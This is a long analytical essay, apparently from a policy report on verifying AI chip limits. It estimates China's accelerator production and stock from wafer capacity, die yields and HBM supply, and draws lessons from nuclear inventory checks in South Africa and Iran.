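Huawei's designs are also becoming harder to take apart. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) describes Huawei's first phone processor with logic dies stacked on top of each other. Different fabs could have made the layers, so a laboratory has to examine each one. Huawei said in September 2026 that the processor contains no American-made components (Amir 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). A teardown can test that claim for the parts inside, but it can't show whether SMIC used American machines to make them.

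It may also become hard to tell which fab made a chip. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, on the government's instructions, according to STEEL Team and colleagues. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that Hua Hong is reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's work on Huawei's AI chips. Huawei is also building its own fabs and cooperates with SMIC on process technology. Dies from all these plants could have nearly the same dimensions, so a laboratory might identify the process correctly and still not know which plant to inspect. Reference samples from every declared plant would help if each plant's machines leave consistent small differences, but nobody has publicly shown that they do.

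The overall chip balance requires knowing only that a die is Chinese, but a teardown cannot show how many such dies exist. Ten accelerators with SMIC logic and CXMT memory would look the same in the laboratory whether SMIC had made enough dies for a hundred thousand accelerators or a million.

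## Estimating China's chip output from outside

Outsiders can't count the accelerators China makes, so analysts estimate how many its plants could have made. They estimate how many silicon wafers the plants process, how many dies fit on each wafer and how many of those dies work. A logic die is little use without memory, so they separately estimate how many accelerators the memory supply could support and take the smaller total. SMIC and Huawei publish very few of the numbers this requires, so analysts have to multiply several guesses together, which compounds the errors.

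### From wafers to accelerators

The calculation for logic is

accelerators a year = wafer starts a month × 12 × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ logic dies per accelerator

TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also uses SMIC's wafer capacity and die yield to judge how much computing power China could produce.

The number of dies per wafer is the easy part, because it depends only on geometry. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, a common approximation is

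dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ 4*A* − π*d* ÷ √(2*A*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second subtracts the rectangular dies cut off by the wafer's round edge. Advanced fabs use wafers 300 millimetres across. For the 665-square-millimetre die of Huawei's Ascend 910C, the formula gives 106 − 26, or about 80 dies per wafer. For the Ascend 950's die of roughly 400 square millimetres, it gives about 143.

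In Patel and colleagues' baseline scenario, SMIC assigns at most 20,000 wafers a month to Ascend dies. That is 240,000 wafers a year, with room for about 19 million 910C dies. Each 910C accelerator uses two dies, so SMIC could supply dies for 9.6 million accelerators a year if every die worked. Because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies, Patel and colleagues' statement that they would produce "millions of Ascend die per month" can't be right. Millions a year would fit the rest of their figures.

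Most of the uncertainty comes from yield. The simplest model, named after the mathematician Poisson, assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die. The share of dies with no defect is then

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the die's area in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre. The exponent explains why yield falls so steeply with die size. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those dies work, *D* is about 0.26, and only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same process would work. At the same defect density, the yield would be 18 percent for the 910C's die and 35 percent for the 950's.

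The 70 percent is an assumption. The table shows what 20,000 wafers a month would produce in a year at several defect densities, before packaging losses. It counts a 910C as 0.8 H100e and a 950 as 0.5.

| Defects per cm² | 910C die yield | 910Cs a year | H100e | 950 die yield | 950s a year | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9.6 million | 7.7 million | 100% | 17.2 million | 8.6 million |
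| 0.1 | 51% | 4.9 million | 3.9 million | 67% | 11.5 million | 5.8 million |
| 0.2 | 26% | 2.5 million | 2.0 million | 45% | 7.7 million | 3.9 million |
| 0.26 | 18% | 1.7 million | 1.4 million | 35% | 6.1 million | 3.0 million |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.3 million | 0.3 million | 14% | 2.3 million | 1.2 million |

Increasing defect density from 0.1 to 0.5 per square centimetre cuts 910C output by a factor of 14 but 950 output by a factor of only five. Huawei's move to smaller dies therefore increased the computing power it can get from a wafer and made that amount somewhat easier to estimate.

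The Poisson model probably understates output. Defects tend to cluster, so several often land on one die and miss the neighbouring dies. A standard model that allows for moderate clustering, fitted to the same phone processor, gives a yield of 24 percent for the 910C's die instead of 18 percent. Designers can also switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a slightly slower product.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

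Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for advanced chips (7-nanometre class and finer) at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call the estimate conservative, and it leaves out the fabs Huawei is building for itself, which by some accounts could together produce more than SMIC.

The capacity figures come without a derivation, but the evidence presented with them is mostly about equipment. Chipmaking machines are expensive, few companies sell them, and the sales appear in trade data and company accounts. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on such machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. Analysts can also watch new cleanrooms being built.

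A fab's equipment shows what it could make, which may differ a good deal from what it does make. ASML's NXT:1980 machine, which export rules still allow into some SMIC plants, can print 7-nanometre chips as well as the older kinds that SMIC officially buys it for. Advanced chips have finer patterns that need more passes through the machine, so a plant that switches to them produces fewer wafers. An analyst who knew exactly how many machines SMIC had would still have to guess how it was using them.

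Patel and colleagues also have to guess how SMIC divides its advanced wafers among customers. In 2025 SMIC gave a fairly small share to Ascend chips, since phone processors are smaller, yield better and make more commercial sense. They warn that Ascend's share could grow quickly, because other Chinese phone companies can still order from TSMC, which would let SMIC make fewer phone chips.

One estimate is that Huawei could build more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if logic dies were the only limit, which would take 10 million good dies. SMIC could make that many from 20,000 wafers a month at a 52 percent yield, or from 60,000 at about 17 percent. An outsider would find it hard to tell which is closer to the truth. If SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month and gets the higher yield, it would have 40,000 a month left for something else.

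SMIC's accounts do little to narrow estimates of its advanced chip output. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At the $10,000 a wafer assumed earlier for TSMC, 60,000 advanced wafers a month would earn $1.8 billion a quarter, or 56 percent of SMIC's revenue. The total is consistent with advanced chips earning that much, but also with SMIC charging less per wafer or processing fewer advanced wafers than analysts think.

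SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed part of the growth to AI. But the AI-related products he listed were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which are used alongside an accelerator and don't do its computing.

### The memory limit

Most analysts think the supply of memory has limited Huawei's accelerator output more than the supply of logic dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but thought Huawei would finish only 805,000 accelerators in total because it lacked the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They also cite trade talks with the United States, in which Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM but not for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

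A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, usually in eight stacks of 16, so the memory limit is roughly

910Cs = HBM stacks × packaging yield ÷ 8

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the production that each source of memory could support. The units in the table are Epoch AI's, and the split of the 880,000 H100e follows from its performance figures.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
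|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left over from earlier years | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The figure for the 950PR is a reported Huawei shipping target. Epoch AI checks only that CXMT makes enough ordinary memory to meet it. Epoch infers that the 950PR does not use HBM partly from a purported photograph, which shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. If this inference is right, 43 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026 is limited only by logic and packaging, not by HBM.

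The 910C row is based on how much foreign HBM Huawei had left at the end of 2025. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by the time US controls took full effect. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and the compliance deadline. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stockpile, or about 166 million gigabytes, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used it to build roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that one package in five failed and its memory was lost, so Huawei would have used about 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

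That remainder is sensitive to the packaging yield, which only Huawei and its packaging partners know. If 70 percent of packages worked instead of 80, Huawei would have used up more of its memory and could build only 150,000 more 910Cs. With a yield of 90 percent, it could build 410,000. The difference is about 210,000 H100e, five times the hidden stock that Plan A would tolerate.

Smuggling accounts for the increase from 280,000 to 430,000. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold restricted memory to China, treated everything above their normal revenue as smuggling, and converted the excess to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. It concludes that smuggled HBM went into some of the 2025 accelerators and left more of the stockpile for 2026, but calls the estimate "highly uncertain and speculative". Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that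 this route had closed. But Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, believe that some Chinese companies still get foreign HBM, for instance inside partly assembled modules that a packaging company takes apart after import.

### How much HBM China makes

Once the foreign stockpile is gone, the estimate depends mainly on CXMT. The calculation is like the one for logic, with an extra step for stacking:

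HBM stacks = wafers × memory dies per wafer × die yield × stacking yield ÷ dies per stack

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was using about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. For HBM with eight memory layers, they assume that 35 percent of dies work and that 70 percent of stacks survive assembly, so about a quarter of the silicon ends up in a usable stack.

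Suppose a memory die covers 120 square millimetres. The geometric formula gives about 530 dies per wafer, and each wafer yields about 16 working stacks. If CXMT started 10,000 HBM wafers a month for a year, it would make 1.9 million stacks. At 30,000 a month, it would make 5.8 million.

Published forecasts for 2026 are about as far apart. Patel and colleagues expected roughly 2 million Chinese HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Grunewald expected 7 million. The extra 5 million stacks would be enough for 625,000 more 910Cs, or 500,000 H100e, if none were lost in packaging. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM implies only 960,000 stacks, at four per accelerator, but this figure covers only Huawei and leaves out packaging losses.

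Timing alone could produce a gap this large. CXMT's HBM capacity may grow sixfold during 2026, so a forecaster who applies the December rate to the whole year gets a far higher total than one who follows the increase month by month. Finished accelerators also lag behind wafer production. Epoch AI treats Wang and colleagues' numbers as year-end rates and allows five months for the lag, which together cut its estimate of Huawei's output of accelerators with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

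Some evidence supports the low figures from 2025. CXMT had to publish accounts before listing its shares in Shanghai, and Wang and colleagues found that ordinary memory brought in about 99 percent of its 2025 revenue of $8.6 billion. If all the rest came from HBM at $15 a gigabyte, CXMT sold about 360,000 stacks of 16 gigabytes, enough for 45,000 910Cs. The price is a guess, and a state-backed company might sell to Huawei for less. But even if the price is off by a factor of two or three, the number of stacks is still small. We can't use these accounts to check the forecasts for 2026, when CXMT planned to expand its HBM production.

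Later reports suggest the expansion is difficult. CXMT first made small quantities of HBM3E, a more advanced type, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. It then decided to begin regular production even though as little as 20 percent of its output was usable, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, puts the usable share at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, and expects production to start by the end of the year.

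These yields are close to the 25 percent that Wang and colleagues assumed for an older and easier type of HBM, so CXMT may be doing slightly better than they expected, or the sources may have counted losses at a different stage. Even within the reported range, a 30 percent yield gives 50 percent more stacks than a 20 percent yield. HBM3E wafers that CXMT starts in December won't be in finished accelerators until about May, so the decision hardly affects the total for 2026.

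CXMT limits its HBM output partly for business reasons. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary memory currently earns higher margins and provides more than three times as many bits per wafer. A government that wanted hidden accelerators wouldn't care much about margins. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have a capacity of about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Under the illustrative figures above, moving 1 percent of that to HBM would yield about 680,000 stacks a year. After packaging losses, Huawei could use them in Ascend 950DTs totaling roughly 70,000 H100e. CXMT would first have to convert the production lines, but a 1 percent shift would be hard to see in its total output.

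### What the companies say

Huawei announces a lot about its chips but very little about how many it makes. In September 2026, its rotating chairman David Wang said it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that join many accelerators, to over 370 customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that Wang did not say how many chips a supernode contains. If each had 384, like Huawei's CloudMatrix system, the total would be more than 384,000 accelerators. If each had 8,192, like the system Huawei planned to ship at the end of 2026, the total would be over 8 million, far more than anyone thinks Huawei has made. The announcement is therefore compatible with nearly every estimate of Huawei's output.

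Huawei chairman Eric Xu said that the company's Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales in China, according to DIGITIMES (2026). US export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips out of that market, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei makes.

Huawei has also moved up the release of its Ascend 960 chip. In 2025, it planned to release the chip in the last quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). It now plans to release one version, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third. An earlier launch could mean that production is going well, but a company can launch a chip long before it can make many. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted, at the event where it announced the new dates, that supply can't keep up with demand.

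Others in the industry agree that supply is short. SMIC expects shortages to last through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). It ran at 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, though that figure covers all its fabs (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Liang and Li (2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*) consider SMIC's advanced capacity a more immediate problem for Chinese chip companies than their ability to design chips. Huawei blamed its price rise for the Ascend 950DT on tight component supply, according to The Straits Times.

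None of this establishes with much confidence whether logic or memory is the scarce part, and a shortage only shows that output is below demand. Which one is scarce matters to a certifier. If logic were scarce, SMIC could make hidden accelerators only by taking wafers from customers who would notice, but if memory were scarce, it could build up spare logic dies without reducing supply to any customer.

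The source of Huawei's newest memory is also unclear. Huawei says it designed the Ascend 950's memory in-house. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no supplier had been named and that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. CXMT is the obvious candidate, but the memory could be foreign or come from a plant that analysts aren't tracking. DeepSeek's planned site alone would need at least half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026.

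### The spread between estimates

Analysts disagree even about China's output in past years. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, whereas Patel and colleagues estimate 653,000, a difference of about 280,000 H100e.

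According to the same Bloomberg report, Huawei plans to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 accelerators with two dies each. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million accelerators, which would take 3 million dies. Some of the discrepancy may arise because "chip" can mean either a die or a whole accelerator.

The table converts the estimates for 2026 to H100e. The figures based on Grunewald's stacks and on Huawei's reported plan assume that Huawei puts everything into 910Cs and loses nothing in packaging.

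| Estimate for 2026 | Accelerators | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 | 200,000 to 240,000 |
| Grunewald's 7 million Chinese HBM stacks | 875,000 | 700,000 |
| Huawei's plan, as reported by IEEE ComSoc | Up to 800,000 | Up to 640,000 |
| Epoch AI, all kinds of memory | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, if only logic were limited | Over 5 million | Over 4 million |

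The estimates of Chinese HBM in the first three rows differ by a factor of almost six. They are also not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its CXMT wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about CXMT, both will be wrong in the same direction.

The fifth row is probably the best single estimate of Huawei's total output, because it includes the slower memory and the foreign stockpile, both of which Huawei appears to be using. Epoch AI puts the upper limit of Huawei's output at 6 percent of Nvidia's computing power, or about 1.4 million H100e if Nvidia makes what Epoch AI expects. A certifier would also have to add Cambricon and the other Chinese designers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power, so the fifth row implies a national total of roughly 1.1 million H100e.

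The last row shows roughly how much China could make if it secretly solved its memory problem. It is not a forecast, but a certifier can't ignore it.

If Huawei made 880,000 H100e in 2026 and China declared 300,000, the declaration would still be higher than Patel and colleagues' estimate for Chinese HBM. China could say that the foreign stockpile had run out sooner than analysts thought and that the 950PR had sold badly, and outside estimates alone could not disprove this. The undeclared 580,000 H100e would be 14 times what Plan A would leave hidden, 116 times the 5,000 H100e threshold and about 1,800 times the 320 H100e that follows from MIRI's training limit.

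The range of estimates will probably widen as production grows. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million, assuming China has 2 million memory wafer starts a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. That range spans 6 million H100e, more than twice China's estimated stock today.

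## Reconstructing the chips a country already has

Inspectors arriving in China today would find several million accelerators but no list of them. Every later chip balance would depend on the number they accepted as the opening stock. If China left 300,000 H100e out of its first declaration, the balance could show no discrepancy in any later year, because the missing chips would never have been recorded.

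### Building and testing the first list

The country has to write the first declaration, since only its companies know where their chips are. The declaration would need to list each accelerator's serial number, model, owner, location and purchase date. It would also need to cover unfinished parts, such as Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies.

Inspectors would then check the list against records that others kept for unrelated purposes. Chip designers and server makers have sales records. Buyers list servers as assets in their accounts and write off the cost over several years. Data centres keep inventories for maintenance, and inspectors can use their electricity bills to estimate the maximum number of chips that could have been running. For domestic chips, the fab's logs show how many wafers it processed and how many dies passed their tests. Engineers can explain oddities in any of these records,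 such as a month when output collapsed.

Epoch AI has made a similar estimate from outside for CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave disclosed its chip count and power capacity for the end of 2023 and 2024, which implied that each chip added in 2024 needed 1,472 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. Server specifications gave almost the same figure. For 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity, so Epoch AI converted megawatts into chips and checked the result against revenue. The chips should have earned about $4.9 billion, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. Epoch AI's estimate is the equivalent of 781,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of only about 3 percent either way.

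CoreWeave wants investors to know how much hardware it has, but Huawei publishes nothing comparable, and a government hiding chips would keep them out of the accounts. Even a 3 percent error on a stock of 3 million H100e would be 90,000 H100e.

Public inventories of data centres are also improving. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Coverage of China is weaker, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's figures for China as lower bounds.

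Chips that burnt out before the agreement are another problem, because no inspector witnessed their disposal. If inspectors accepted such losses as the explanation for 5 percent of 3 million H100e, they would leave 150,000 H100e unverified. They should probably accept that a chip burnt out only if the owner can produce it or its replacement appears in a supplier's warranty records.

### How many chips China has

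The two estimates behind the 2.8 million H100e figure date from spring 2026 and use different methods. ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate adds up the chips China could have obtained by each route. Its 90 percent range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The last column below shows each route's rough share of the uncertainty about chips inside China, calculated by treating the errors as independent and comparing the squared widths of the ranges.

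| Source | Central estimate, H100e | 90 percent range | Share of uncertainty inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 2% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 80% |
| Domestic designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 18% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Not in China |

More than a third of the total is therefore in other countries, where Chinese companies use it over the internet. This part is also the least certain, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. These chips belong in the chip balances of countries such as Malaysia and the United States.

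Without them, China had about 1.8 million H100e on its own territory, with a range of very roughly 1.4 million to 2.7 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. The range for domestic production may be too narrow, though, since published estimates of Huawei's 910C output in 2025 alone differ by about 280,000 H100e. Domestic production should also become a larger source of uncertainty as it grows.

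The 1.8 million figure is for roughly the end of 2025. Adding about 1.1 million H100e of domestic output in 2026 and a small number of lawful imports gives about 3 million for December 2026, not counting this year's smuggling or any failures. Taking 1.5 percent of that gives 45,000, which happens to be close to the 42,000 that follows from ChinaTalk's original total.

Epoch AI has two other totals, one for computing power that Chinese companies own and one for computing power that goes to China. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. It left out smuggled and rented chips and counted only Huawei among Chinese designers. In October 2026, a newer Epoch AI project used customs and production data to estimate where chips end up. According to Epoch AI's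 *AI chips*, about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to China. The customs method may count some smuggled chips that sales records assign to other countries.

The closest thing to an official declaration is a government speech that a reader cited in a comment on ChinaTalk's article. In it, an official put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). That is about 1.6 million H100e if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training, but about 800,000 if the figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. An inspectorate would have to specify the precision when asking a country to declare its computing power.

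### Working backwards from use

The demand-side estimate, also from ChinaTalk, starts with what people in China do with AI. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and similar uses would keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The article assumes that working chips are busy 55 percent of the time, which implies 431,000 installed. It adds 128,000 for training, based on figures published by DeepSeek and on guesses about how many models other companies train. The total is a minimum of 558,000 H100e.

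The article assumes that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve. The final step therefore divides 558,000 by 20 percent, which gives 2.8 million. Assuming 30 percent would give 1.9 million, and assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million.

This step seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are installed but idle, so dividing it by the share of chips in use inflates the total. About 237,000 chips are running for everyday use, plus an average of 34,000 for training. Dividing that sum by 20 percent gives only about 1.4 million H100e. The close match with the supply-side estimate is therefore weak evidence that either estimate is right. A demand estimate also could not reveal a store of unused chips, because those chips serve no demand.

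### Lawful sales and the H200

Lawful imports are the best-known part of China's chip stock because they appear in sellers' accounts. ChinaTalk's figures, mostly from Epoch AI's data, cover the successive chip models that US rules allowed.

| Accelerator | Main sales period in China | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
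| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |

Even here, the sources disagree. The market research firm IDC, cited by Tom's Hardware, counted 160,000 AMD units shipped in China in 2025, more than four times ChinaTalk's total for all years. IDC may be counting weaker cards that ChinaTalk leaves out. But if the extra units were all MI308Xs, they would add more than 80,000 H100e. Nvidia's and AMD's shipping records could settle this quickly.

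The newest lawful imports are H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s but have more memory. After the United States began considering licences in January 2026, Tang and Tran cited an estimate that the rules would allow China to buy just under a million H200s. The Chinese government was less enthusiastic about the imports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries came in August and that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

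Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and planned no more shipments, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. Several large internet companies had reportedly received about 10,000 each.

About 600,000 more H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them. At the same price, they would be worth about $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter, so it is unclear who owned them. Their combined computing power equals about a fifth of the mainland's total. A treaty would have to specify whether chips in Hong Kong count as China's, and inspectors would want to seal the warehouse on the first day.

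### South Africa opens its books

Nuclear inspectors have reconstructed an uncounted stock before. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in September 1991. In a transcript published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, the inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that the South Africans had melted the bomb uranium into ingots and presented it as their initial inventory. Inspectors could weigh the ingots, but they also had to find out whether the country had made more bomb uranium.

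South Africa first offered the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant, which had made the uranium for its bombs. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes these records as welcome but insufficient. The inspectors also obtained the plant's accounts, its electricity use since 1980, records from a second enrichment plant, and figures for imports and transfers. Many of these records went back to the mid-1970s and had survived by luck, since safeguards agreements required countries to keep records for only five years.

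The main check was to balance the uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates:

U-235 in enriched product = U-235 fed in − U-235 left in depleted uranium − losses

A small error in a large term can badly distort the answer. In an invented example, a plant takes in 1,500 kilograms of U-235 and leaves 900 in the depleted uranium, so 600 go into the product. If the 900 figure is wrong by 10 percent, the estimate of the product is off by 90 kilograms, more than three significant quantities. The depleted uranium was South Africa's weak point because the plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless.

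The first balance showed a discrepancy at both plants. Inspectors made four more visits, reviewed many thousands of records and questioned officials about particular periods of operation and shutdown. They also studied technical reports on chemical losses specific to the pilot plant. By September 1993, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they had substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy and concluded that its declared output was consistent with what it could have made. The second plant, designed for low-enriched uranium, still had an unexplained discrepancy, which the agency had given lower priority.

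Neither report gives the size of what remained. Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that South Africa had 731 ± 24 kilograms of roughly 90 percent enriched uranium, enough for 12 bombs. Cochran also estimated that a further two bombs' worth was unaccounted for, which would be about 120 kilograms, a sixth of the stock and more than four significant quantities. The IAEA, with far better access, judged that the pilot plant's figures agreed within normal uncertainty. So the best-known success in this field ended with a judgement that the records were consistent, and an outsider could still dispute two bombs' worth of material.

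The inspectors also missed two nuclear test shafts that South Africa had dug in the 1970s at a military site in the Kalahari Desert. They visited the site in 1992 and correctly found no evidence that anyone had used it to test nuclear explosives. The president revealed the weapons programme only in March 1993, after officials had destroyed most of the classified documents. This secrecy had little effect on the uranium accounts, because inspectors could check how much uranium existed without knowing what it had been for.

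### Iran and the missing count

Iran's centrifuge program is a case where production records were kept and then stopped. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA monitored the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, the spinning parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Counting these parts gave an upper bound on the number of centrifuges Iran could have built, much as counting logic dies would for accelerators.

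In February 2021, nearly three years after the United States had left the deal, Iran stopped giving inspectors this access. The cameras kept recording under a temporary arrangement, but Iran held the footage. After an attack on a workshop at Karaj that June, Iran removed the cameras there, and the recording from one of them was missing. In June 2022, Iran had the deal's remaining cameras taken down. Inspectors put some back at workshops in Isfahan in 2023 but could not see the footage.

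The IAEA told its board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed in declared plants, but couldn't tell how many more Iran had made and stored elsewhere. Any new baseline would depend on Iran's own records and remain uncertain.

The gap has since widened. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. A deal in September to resume inspections collapsed within months. By November 2025, the IAEA had also lost track of the enriched uranium at the bombed sites, including most of a stock of about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. Renewed war in 2026 is unlikely to have made either count easier.

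For chips, even a short gap in monitoring would matter. If China makes 1.1 million H100e a year, two weeks without monitoring would leave 42,000 H100e in doubt. Inspectors could use the fab's logs to account for some of that, if they trusted the logs. Baker recommends setting up a limited verification system early, with powers that governments can expand later. For the opening stock, a useful first step would be an order to preserve sales, production and disposal records before anyone has agreed on limits.

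### Where the comparison breaks down

In one respect, inspectors of a fab would have better material than the team in South Africa. A modern fab's software follows each batch of wafers through hundreds of steps, and test machines record which dies work. These logs are far more detailed than enrichment records from the 1970s, and a forger would have to make them agree with machine logs, purchases of chemicals and customers' receipts.

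But they have a similar weak point, because scrap is worth little to a fab, as depleted uranium was to South Africa. At the assumed 18 percent yield, 20,000 wafers a month would give SMIC about 288,000 working Ascend 910C dies and 1.3 million failures. If SMIC recorded 66,000 good dies a month as failures, its scrap figure would be 5 percent too high and its output figure 23 percent too low. The hidden dies would be enough for 33,000 accelerators a month.

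Inspectors in South Africa could test the depleted uranium, which still held evidence of how much U-235 the plant had extracted. Chipmaking leaves no comparable evidence. A fab's waste and electricity use depend on how many wafers it processes, and would look much the same whether the wafers carried phone processors or accelerators, and whether or not the dies worked. Keeping every failed die for inspection would help with future production, but not with past production whose failed dies the fab has already thrown away.

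South Africa's bomb uranium fitted in a safe, and 300,000 H100e of Ascend 910Cs, packed without servers, would probably fit in a few shipping containers. The two cases differ more in cooperation than in size. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it, whereas China would still be using most of its chips and would have commercial and military reasons to limit access to the records.

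### How fast an uncounted stock loses importance

Uranium-235 will outlast any treaty, but chips break and newer ones outperform them. If a fraction *f* of the hidden chips fails each year and the declared stock grows by a factor *g*, then after *t* years

hidden chips as a share of declared stock = initial share × ((1 − *f*) ÷ *g*)^*t*

Suppose that China declares 3 million H100e and hides 300,000, that 10 percent of the hidden chips fail each year, and that China adds no new ones to the hidden stock. The table uses three growth rates for the declared stock. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and if additions kept growing at that rate, the total stock would eventually grow equally fast. Domestic production alone would have increased China's stock by a factor of about 1.6 in 2026. The last row assumes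 a freeze in which China only replaces declared chips that fail.

| Growth of declared stock | Hidden share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to fall to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 3.6% | 0.5% | 0.06% | 1.9 years |
| 1.6 times a year | 5.6% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 3.3 years |
| None | 9.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% | 18 years |

With the growth that Plan A allows, a mistake in the estimate of the opening stock would become tolerable fairly soon, because it would shrink relative to the total stock. Inspectors could then concentrate on new production.

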